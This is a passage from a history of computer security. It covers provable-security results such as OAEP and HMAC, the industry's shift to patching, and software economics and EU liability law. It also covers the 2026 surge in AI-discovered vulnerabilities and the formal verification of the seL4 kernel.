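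Each bit of the message becomes a number as long as n. If n has 1,024 bits, a 128-bit key becomes 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 bits when encrypted, whereas plain RSA could carry it in 1,024 bits. Joye and Libert, in *Efficient Cryptosystems From 2k-th Power Residue Symbols*, call the scheme elegant but "quite wasteful in bandwidth". Manuel Blum and Goldwasser soon found a version that added only a fixed length to each message, but it was still slow. Later schemes that also protected against attackers who tamper with messages were even slower.

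Bellare gives two other reasons why engineers hardly used these proofs. Theorists built everything from number theory and ignored ciphers like DES, although most real systems relied on them. Their theorems were also asymptotic, meaning they showed that an attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer. An engineer could not tell from such a theorem whether 1,024 bits was long enough, or how much data one key could safely encrypt. Rogaway recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that cryptographers used to associate provable security with inefficient proof-of-concept designs.

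### The random oracle model

In the 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out to prove results about components engineers already used. One was the hash function, which anyone can compute and which turns an input of any length into a short string that looks random. Engineers used hash functions such as MD5 for many purposes, but no formal definition captured everything they expected these functions to do.

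In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed treating the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary box that anyone, including the attacker, can query. It answers each new query with random bits and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. The designer proves the scheme secure using the box, then replaces the box with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway stressed that this last step is heuristic, because a real hash function has a short description and so cannot be random.

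One of their encryption schemes shows the benefit of this. To send a message x, the sender picks a random number r and sends r encrypted with RSA, along with x masked with the box's output for r. Masking combines two strings with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they agree, so applying the same mask again removes it.

Until the attacker asks the box about r, the box's answer is random bits the attacker has never seen, so x is perfectly hidden. An attacker who wins the game must therefore ask about r. The wrapper answers in place of the box, so it sees every question. It encrypts each one with RSA and checks whether the result matches the ciphertext. When one matches, the wrapper has found r and reversed RSA without the primes.

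With a 1,024-bit n, an encrypted 128-bit key now takes 1,024 + 128 = 1,152 bits, less than a hundredth of what Goldwasser and Micali's scheme needs. The sender performs one RSA operation instead of at least one multiplication per bit.

### Bounds with numbers in them

Bellare and Rogaway also replaced asymptotic statements with formulas. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) did this for cipher block chaining (CBC), one of the most common ways to encrypt long messages with ciphers like DES. CBC avoids the problem of repeated blocks by combining each message block with the previous ciphertext block, again by exclusive-or, before encrypting it.

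Even with a perfect cipher, CBC leaks something when two blocks of ciphertext happen to be equal. Equal outputs mean that the inputs to the cipher were equal too. Writing P for message blocks, C for ciphertext blocks and ⊕ for exclusive-or:

P_i ⊕ C_(i−1) = P_j ⊕ C_(j−1), and so P_i ⊕ P_j = C_(i−1) ⊕ C_(j−1)

The eavesdropper can see everything on the right, and so learns how the two message blocks differ. Anyone who already knows one of them can work out the other.

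A set of q blocks contains about q²/2 pairs. If each block has n bits, a given pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the chance of at least one match is at most about q²/2^(n+1).

| Block size | Blocks encrypted with one key | Amount of data | Bound on the chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2^20 | 8.4 MB | 2^−25, or 1 in 34 million |
| 64 bits | 2^32 | 34 GB | 1/2 |
| 128 bits | 2^32 | 69 GB | 2^−65, or 1 in 37 billion billion |

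The true probability in the second row is about 39%, so the bound is fairly close. The term in the 1997 theorem is about twice as large, and the theorem adds another term for any weakness in the cipher itself.

The table implies that a key used with 64-bit blocks should be changed long before it has encrypted 34 GB. Cryptographers gave this advice, but the international standards body ISO treated anything up to 2^32 blocks as safe. *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) reported that web browsers and the libraries that encrypt web traffic observed neither limit, because they did not change keys during a connection. People had dismissed the danger because an attacker needs to know part of the message already and gains only a few secret bits per gigabyte. Bhargavan and Leurent used matching blocks to recover a login cookie from a web connection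 encrypted with 3DES, which applies DES three times, and a password sent over a private network that used the cipher Blowfish. Neither attack needed a flaw in the cipher. AES, the US standard since 2001, uses 128-bit blocks.

Formulas also let cryptographers compare proofs. Bellare points out that a wasteful reduction forces the designer to use longer keys to get the same guarantee, which makes the scheme slower. A better proof can therefore make a scheme faster by allowing shorter keys, without changing how it works. Attacks limit how much a proof can be improved. For a method of authenticating messages with CBC, Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway proved security up to roughly 2^(n/2) messages. Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot had an attack that worked at about that number, so no proof could do much better.

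### OAEP, 1994 to 2001

Engineers who used RSA in the early 1990s usually added random padding to a message before encrypting it. The most widely used format came from a standard called PKCS#1, which web browsers followed, and it had no proof. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway proposed a replacement, Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP). It uses two hash functions, G and H:

1. Add a run of zeros to the end of the message, and pick a random string r.
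2. Mask the lengthened message with G(r). Call the result s.
3. Mask r with H(s). Call the result t.
4. Join s and t, and encrypt them with RSA.

The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the message if the zeros are missing. The ciphertext is at most as long as n, so an encrypted 128-bit key takes 1,024 bits, as it did with the old padding.

Bellare and Rogaway wanted OAEP to resist attackers who do more than eavesdrop. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon had defined a game for a stronger attack, called an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker may submit any ciphertexts and see them decrypted, both before and after receiving the target ciphertext, but may not submit the target itself. Few real systems decrypt messages for strangers, so this may seem to give the attacker far too much power.

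In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that real systems could leak enough information for an attacker to decrypt a message. A server using the old PKCS#1 padding might reveal whether a ciphertext decrypted to something in the right format. An attacker could send many altered versions of a captured ciphertext, note which ones the server accepted, and gradually work out the original message. RSA's standards group responded by adopting OAEP in version 2.0 of PKCS#1. According to Bellare, it did so because OAEP had a proof against chosen-ciphertext attacks and was just as practical. OAEP stopped Bleichenbacher's attack, although its designers had not thought of it in 1994.

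The proof, however, had a gap. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* traced it to how the wrapper answers the attacker's decryption requests. The wrapper has no private key, so it relies on the attacker's queries to G and H. An attacker who builds a valid ciphertext should have to ask for G(r) and H(s), and the wrapper can work out the message from those queries. But the attacker might alter the target ciphertext into a new one that contains the same r. The person who encrypted the target has already used G(r), so the attacker never needs to ask for it. The wrapper then rejects a ciphertext that a real receiver would accept, and the argument fails.

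Bellare and Rogaway had proved that OAEP had a property called "plaintext awareness", and had claimed without proof that this made it secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The property guaranteed security only against attackers who had to stop requesting decryptions once they received the target ciphertext. Shoup also proved that no standard reduction that worked for every trapdoor function could show OAEP was secure against attackers who could continue. He offered a variant, OAEP+, that replaced the zeros with a hash of the message and r. OAEP+ had a complete proof and was essentially as efficient as OAEP.

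OAEP turned out to be secure when used with RSA. Shoup found a proof for RSA with the exponent 3, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then found one for every exponent in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They showed that recovering s alone is as hard as recovering s and t together. Given a program that recovers s, they run it on two related ciphertexts and solve a simple equation to find t. Shoup remarked that RSA-OAEP was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because the proof depends on algebraic properties of RSA that the original argument did not use.

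The repaired guarantee was quantitatively weaker. The wrapper has to try pairs of the attacker's hash queries, so an attacker who made 2^60 queries to each function would leave it at least 2^120 pairs to try. Factoring a 1,024-bit number directly would take far less work, so the theorem does not rule out such an attacker. Shoup's proof for exponent 3 avoided most of this loss.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other people read and use it. That process did expose the mistake in the OAEP proof, but it took six years, and by then the proof had helped put the scheme into a standard. The repair came much faster. Code comments in ETSI-hosted copies of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, date Shoup's discovery to November 2000 and the new proof to December.

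### HMAC

Provable security spread more quickly in message authentication. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code for each message, which lets the receiver detect forgeries. An obvious method is to hash the key followed by the message. This is insecure with MD5 or SHA-1 because those functions process their input one block at a time. An attacker who sees the code for one message can continue the hash from where it stopped and compute a valid code for a longer message.

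Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk presented HMAC in 1996. It hashes the key and the message, then hashes the key with the first result. The attacker never sees the first result and so cannot continue hashing from it. The proof shows that a forger would have to break one of a few specific properties of the hash function, all weaker than behaving like a random oracle.

HMAC takes little more computation than hashing alone. SHA-1 processes data in 64-byte blocks, and a 1,500-byte packet takes 24 blocks to hash and 27 with HMAC. Programmers could call the hash function they already had without modifying it, and could replace it later if someone found a weakness. US export rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, so HMAC also avoided an obstacle that had hurt the A1 systems. The internet's standards body published a specification in February 1997, and within two years HMAC was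 part of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

OAEP required about as little computation relative to its rivals as HMAC did, but it had to replace a padding scheme that browsers and servers already used, and the standard changed only after a public attack. HMAC was introduced while engineers were still deciding how to authenticate internet traffic.

### The objection to random oracles

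The proofs for OAEP still depended on a random oracle, an idealized random function that stands in for a hash function. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

The main idea is to hide a trap in the scheme. It treats an incoming message as a program, runs that program with its own text as the input, and reveals the secret key if the output matches the box's answer to the same message. With a truly random box, an attacker has practically no chance of finding a program that predicts the answer. But any real hash function is a short program that everyone has. The attacker sends that program as the message, the outputs match, and the scheme gives up its key. (The full construction needs further machinery so that the scheme can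 check long computations quickly.)

Many people had believed that a proof with a random oracle at least meant that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. Canetti and colleagues constructed schemes for which this was false, but they called those schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that the schemes people actually used had the same problem.

Practitioners replied that nobody would design such a scheme except to make this point. Bellare argued that real attacks on schemes combining hash functions with number theory usually treat the hash function as random anyway, and the proof rules those attacks out. *The Random Oracle Model* adds that no practical protocol with such a proof had been broken when used with a good hash function, which at the time still included SHA-1. This evidence comes from experience, like the evidence cryptographers had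 for DES, and a single discovery could change it.

Designers could also avoid random oracles, at a price. The table compares the main public-key schemes of the period.

| Scheme | Attacker in the proof | What the proof assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and Micali, 1982 | Listens only | Recognising squares modulo n is hard | 131,072 bits to send a 128-bit key |
| Dolev, Dwork and Naor, 1991 | Chosen ciphertexts | Reversing RSA is hard | Many orders of magnitude above any practical scheme |
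| OAEP with RSA, 1994 | Chosen ciphertexts, with a full proof from 2001 | Reversing RSA is hard, and the hash functions act as random oracles | About the same as unproved RSA padding |
| Cramer and Shoup, 1998 | Chosen ciphertexts | A newer, less studied problem is hard | Decryption about five times as costly as OAEP |

Bellare thought nobody could say whether OAEP or the Cramer–Shoup scheme had the better guarantee, because their assumptions were not comparable. None of these proofs covered implementation errors or attackers who measure decryption time or power use. The industry chose OAEP. MasterCard and Visa had already included it in their protocol for encrypting card numbers online, and it took no more computation than a padding with no proof.

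## Why patching became the normal practice, 2001 to 2026

In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

James Anderson's panel called "penetrate and patch" futile in 1972. By 2001 almost everyone relied on it, and did it badly. Over the next fifteen years the software industry turned it into an organised system.

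### How the industry organised patching

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent a memo telling staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and reviewed old code. From 2004 it required most products to follow the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of rules for developers. They had to write a threat model for each design, avoid certain C functions that often caused buffer overflows, run tools that search code for common mistakes, and pass a security review before release. Following these rules removes some flaws before customers receive the program, but it doesn't prove anything about the finished program.

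In October 2003 Microsoft began to release its patches once a month, on a Tuesday. Companies usually test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something else, and a fixed date let them plan the work. But a patch also helps attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack machines whose owners have not yet updated. Automatic updates shorten the time those machines are exposed, and in 2004 Microsoft began pressing home users to turn them on.

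People also needed a common way to refer to flaws. Two companies might describe the same flaw under different names, so a customer could not tell whether one patch dealt with both warnings. In 1999 the research organisation MITRE started Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2014-0160.

Many companies now pay outsiders who report flaws. Netscape offered the first well-known *bug bounty* in 1995, Google started one in 2010, and Microsoft followed in 2013. In 2016 the Pentagon, which had once hired tiger teams, invited the public to attack some of its websites. About 1,400 people signed up and found 138 valid flaws. The exercise cost about $150,000, and the Defense Secretary estimated that a conventional audit would have cost over $1 million.

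Fuzzing made bugs even easier to find. In the late 1980s, Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed or hung at least a quarter of them. Later fuzzers also record which parts of a program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code, make small changes to it, and try again, so they test progressively deeper parts of the program without human guidance. By 2023, Google's free fuzzing service had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects.

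Google started that service after a flaw called Heartbleed became public in April 2014. The flaw, a bug in the OpenSSL library, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but very few people were paid to maintain it. The project gained money and volunteers after Heartbleed. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, the number of changes per month had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. This work improved OpenSSL but lengthened its list of known flaws, so a short list may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

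### Why insecure software sold

This system made repairs cheaper, but it gave companies little reason to sell software with fewer flaws. Ross Anderson explained why in economic terms in a 2001 paper.

An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because developers write more programs for it. Customers who own those programs then find it expensive to switch. The first company to become popular may therefore keep the whole market, while a company that spends an extra year on security may lose it. Anderson thought it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A1 systems had come out late and lacked features, which put their makers at a disadvantage in this market.

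Software buyers also cannot count undiscovered flaws. They can compare speed and features, but they will not pay much extra for a product with fewer flaws when they cannot tell which product that is. Anderson illustrated the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof, a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will pay at most the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

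Security evaluations have become less independent. Under the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it meant to use itself. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses and pays the evaluator, and can look for one who asks few questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory.

Finally, the losses often fall on someone else. When US bank customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

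The 2017 theft from Equifax, a US credit agency, fits the same pattern. Attackers took records on about 147 million people through a flaw whose patch had been available for two months. Most of the victims had never chosen to do business with Equifax.

### What European law has changed

Software companies have long used licence terms to disclaim responsibility for most losses. Two EU laws now move some of the cost back to them.

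The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act requires manufacturers to patch competently but not to prove that their software is secure.

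The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A missing security update can count as a defect. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date.

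Its scope is also limited to death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It does not cover a company's lost business, or a leak of private data that causes none of these harms, so most victims of a theft like the one at Equifax would get nothing from it. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence may become harder to use as AI tools find more flaws.

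### Whether patching makes software safer

If a program starts with a fixed number of flaws and people keep removing them, the remaining flaws should become harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla doubted that this was happening. He presented the paper at a workshop in 2004 and published it in 2005.

Rescorla started with a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Suppose that publishing it, along with a patch, leads to attacks on unpatched machines that cost $100 million. If the researcher keeps quiet, a criminal may rediscover the flaw, exploit it secretly at a cost of $20 million, and eventually give it away, after which the same $100 million of attacks follow. Writing p for the chance of rediscovery, publication reduces the total damage only if:

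p × ($20 million + $100 million) > $100 million

So p has to be above 83%. If a program contains a huge number of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, so p will be small and publication will do more harm than good.

Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to estimate how quickly flaws were running out in four systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws. He fitted trend lines to the number found in each quarter after release, and none of the systems showed a statistically significant fall. He then grouped 1,391 flaws from a larger set of programs by when the flaws first appeared. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the number found.

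These results do not show that patching fails. With so few flaws per system, a real decline could easily go undetected, and Rescorla described the data as in quite bad shape. The database often did not record when a flaw first entered the code.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), collected better data on one system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security. They reasoned that if OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either. They gathered every vulnerability reported in the 7.5 years after the release of version 2.3 in May 1998, and searched old versions of the source code to find when each had first appeared.

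They found 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. That share is roughly what one would expect, since at least 61% of the code was also unchanged from that version. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. In a statistical model, the estimated rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. Under the same model, people had found an estimated 68% or so of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40.

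Patching therefore seemed to make OpenBSD's old code safer, but slowly. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release, and an attacker needs only one of the remaining 40. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the fall in reports could reflect a loss of interest.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, known flaws per line of code generally fell from one release to the next, though the newest releases look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. The new code in each release, however, showed no steady improvement. Developers kept making the same mistakes, especially memory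 errors, which languages like Rust are designed to prevent.

Even this result may not be typical. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* studied many projects and found no general rise or fall in security bugs, although individual projects often had strong trends. Patching seems to work best on code that changes little while people keep examining it. Most commercial software keeps growing, so its owners add new flaws while they remove old ones.

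### The flood of 2026

AI tools have made software flaws much easier to find. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the number of new CVE records had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that researchers had found most of them with the help of AI, according to the security firm VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on 13 November. A separate count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In June, forecasters had expected about 66,000 for the whole year.

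Part of the increase comes from two organisations adding old flaws to the records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes. But that cannot explain the rise in fixes at software companies. Microsoft was fixing around 100 flaws a month in late 2025. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Microsoft's October 2026 release fixed more flaws than the company had fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported another 1,093 fixes in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update.

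Many software maintainers cannot work at this speed. In 2001 Ross Anderson joked that the defender in his example would eventually send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would block his messages. Anthropic now runs a programme called Glasswing, in which its models look for flaws in widely used software, and keeps a public ledger of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, although some of the reports were probably too recent for maintainers to have dealt with them.

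### Whether patching still copes

Some evidence suggests that defenders are losing ground. Google's researchers counted 141 newly disclosed flaws under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Much of the growth came from flaws that already had patches. The researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare versions of a program and work out what a patch fixed, which used to take a skilled person much longer. If so, owners have less time to install each patch, even as they have far more patches to install.

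Other evidence is more reassuring. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should prioritize patches by which flaws attackers are using, which machines are exposed, and how much damage a break-in would do. The count of flaws also overstates the work for customers, since one Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes. Mozilla, which has paid staff and updates most copies of Firefox automatically, found and fixed 271 bugs with AI for a single release.

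Even at a steady 1.4%, the number of flaws under attack roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400, when the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222. The percentage is also a rough measure. The people who run Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both the total and the number exploited, refuse to divide one by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total without making anyone less safe. The share also depends on what attackers choose to do. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them "for now" (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

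Making bugs easier to search for could eventually favour defenders. The table uses Ross Anderson's example, in which the defender tests 10,000 times as much as the attacker, and shows one year's results if AI multiplies both sides' testing by the same amount.

| Testing by both sides | Share of all bugs the defender finds | Bugs the attacker finds | Attacker's bugs the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
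| As in 2001 | 1% | 1 | About 1 |
| 100 times as much | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 99.995% | 1,000 | Usually none |

At first the attacker gains, because the defender still misses many bugs and the attacker now finds far more of them. With enough testing, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker could use. But the calculation assumes that developers fix every bug as soon as they find it, every customer installs the fix at once, and nobody writes new bugs. The Glasswing figures suggest that the first assumption is far from true.

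Rescorla's argument against publishing flaws also looks weaker now. If attackers and defenders run similar AI models on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret offers less protection than it did in 2005.

Patching has also lasted because most victims recover. Banks refund stolen money, and companies restore files from backups. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program first spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software, wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and lost up to $300 million. The attack destroyed almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network, and one survived only by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had taken the machine that held it offline.

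## The verification of the seL4 kernel, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 a group in Sydney at NICTA, a research organisation funded by the Australian government, began work on a kernel called seL4. It was meant for systems where a failure can't be undone, such as those that control a helicopter. The group wanted a proof about the code itself, which even class A1 of the Orange Book had not required. It finished the first proof in July 2009.

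Earlier attempts had stalled at proving the code correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) describes a UCLA project in the 1970s that spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix. The project completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code, and the simplifications that made proof possible left the kernel about ten times slower. A code proof was completed in 1989 for a kernel called KIT, but that kernel had only 320 lines.

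### Why the kernel had to be small

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug anywhere in it can undo the protection of every program on the machine. Linux runs its device drivers, file systems and network code in this mode, and has grown to tens of millions of lines. A *microkernel* includes only the code that cannot safely run outside it. seL4 is a microkernel that divides processor time between programs, keeps their memory separate, passes messages between them and checks what each one may do. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is small enough to satisfy James Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that people can analyse all of it.

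A program needs a *capability* to use anything in the system. A capability is a token that identifies one object and the actions its holder may take on it. The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs cannot forge them. For example, a program without a capability for the network card cannot access it.

The kernel was small but complex. Gernot Heiser, one of its designers, jokes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that a microkernel is "the black gunk that's left" once the easy parts are gone. Almost every part depends on almost every other. If the kernel keeps a linked list of waiting programs, the team has to prove that every operation leaves the list intact, even operations unrelated to it, because any stray write to memory could damage it.

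The team therefore designed the kernel to be easier to prove correct. Most calls first check the request without changing anything, then carry it out in a phase that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. The kernel also ignores interrupts, the signals devices send when they need service, except at a few chosen points. Otherwise the proof would have to cover an interruption after every instruction.

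Kernel programmers and proof specialists needed a common language, so they settled on a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics. The programmers could run the prototype on a simulated machine, and a tool could translate it into the proof assistant Isabelle. The programmers then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, because Haskell programs need supporting code much larger than seL4 itself. They avoided some C features that complicate proofs, such as "goto" statements and pointers to local variables.

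### Refinement, with a toy scheduler

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The *abstract specification* defines what each call does but not how. The *executable design*, translated from the Haskell, fixes the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C code, together with a mathematical definition of what C statements do.

A program *refines* a specification if everything it can do is something the specification allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that says when a state of the code corresponds to a state of the specification. They had to show that the starting states correspond, and that the following rule holds for every step:

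If state s of the code corresponds to state σ of the specification, and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′.

In a small example, a scheduler, the part of a kernel that decides which program runs next, manages two programs, A with high priority and B with low priority. The specification records only the set of programs that are ready to run. Like seL4's abstract specification, it allows the scheduler to pick any ready program or leave the processor idle. The code keeps a list for each priority and picks the first program on the high-priority list, or on the low-priority list if the high-priority one is empty. R holds when the two lists together contain exactly the programs in the set, once each, and what is running is the same in the specification and the code.

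| Event | Specification: ready set afterwards | What the specification allows | Code: high list, low list afterwards | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {A, B} | Nothing running | [A], [B] | Nothing running |
| Schedule | {A, B} | Run A, run B or stay idle | [A], [B] | Runs A |
| A waits for a message | {B} | Remove A from the set, go idle | [ ], [B] | Removes A from its list, goes idle |
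| Schedule | {B} | Run B or stay idle | [ ], [B] | Runs B |

In every row, the specification allows what the code does, and R still holds afterwards. As in the KSOS proof, induction extends this to any sequence of events. The specification never runs a waiting program, so the code never does either.

If the programmer forgets to remove A from its list when A starts waiting, the set is {B} but the lists are [A] and [B]. R no longer holds, so the proof fails at that step. The error has no visible effect yet, and a test would reveal it only if the scheduler had to choose again before A's message arrived.

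The rule does not require the code to do everything the specification allows, so a scheduler that always stayed idle would also refine this specification. McLean's absurd system showed the same weakness in Bell and LaPadula's rules. The seL4 team reduced the problem by proving refinement twice, from the C code to the executable design and from the design to the abstract specification. The design requires the scheduler to run the highest-priority thread first, so a C scheduler that always stayed idle would fail the proof.

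The proof also needs *invariants*, facts that are true in every state the kernel can reach. In the toy example, one invariant is that no program is on both lists, since otherwise removing A from one would leave it on the other. The seL4 proof needed more than 150 invariants, many far more complicated. The hardest ones concern deletion, where every reference to an object must be gone before the kernel reuses the object's memory. According to Klein and colleagues, invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from specification to design.

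The proof models a user program as able to change any memory it can access and make any call in any order, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Under the proof's assumptions, no user program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or exploit a buffer overflow in it.

### What the proof cost

Published figures for this work count different things. *Proof Statistics*, on the Trustworthy Systems group's website, lists 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The other 1,200 start up the machine. The page also lists about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, but Heiser says that tools generated some of these and people wrote 165,000.

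For effort, the best source is the 2014 paper. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, nearly all of it on the Haskell prototype, and the C version took only two person-months. The proof took 20.5 person-years:

- 9 on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse
- about 0.5 on the two specifications
- 8 on proving that the design refines the abstract specification
- 3 on proving that the C code refines the design.

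The kernel and its proof together took 22.7 person-years. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, had earlier put the total at about 25 in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, including about 12 for the kernel proof itself. The larger total includes exploratory work and models that the team never used.

The published costs per line are harder to reconcile. The last column below divides each cost by the work it covers, assuming 8,700 lines.

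| Cost per line | What it covers | Person-years | Implied cost of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | Whole project, Klein's earlier count | 25 | $244,000 |
| Under $350 | Kernel proof alone, Klein's earlier count | 12 | $254,000 |
| $230 | A similar project by the same team, Klein's estimate | 8 | $250,000 |
| $362 | Kernel and proof, 2014 paper | 22.7 | $139,000 |
| $127 | A new kernel and its proof, 2014 paper's estimate | 8 | $138,000 |

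At the 2014 rate, Klein's 25 person-years would have cost about $400 a line, so the fall from $700 to $362 comes mostly from a cheaper person-year. The $350 and $362 figures are similar only because the first covers half the work at nearly twice the price per person-year.

Klein compared these costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, the successor to the Orange Book. (The team's first paper gave $10,000, which the 2014 paper calls an embarrassing typo.) Level 6 requires no proof about code, so seL4 seems to offer stronger assurance for less money. Klein admits the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security properties rather than full correctness.

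Most software is not certified, so ordinary engineering is the more relevant comparison. A standard model for estimating development effort predicts about four person-years for a kernel of this size. seL4 took 22.7, between five and six times as many, and the team expected a second attempt to take eight, twice as many. A 2012 magazine article claimed that seL4 took 25 times the effort of ordinary engineering. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, suspected that the article had compared the 25 person-years with the one year that a rough, unverified kernel might take.

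### The bugs it found, and the kernel's speed

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144, about one for every 52 lines it covered. Many were typing errors, misread specifications, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware reported "no interrupt" with the value 255, but one line of code checked for zero. Such mistakes were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

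The team had found the deeper flaws earlier, when it compared the design with the abstract specification. The comparison led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of which fixed real errors. Typing errors were common there too, although people had already tested the design quite thoroughly by running the prototype.

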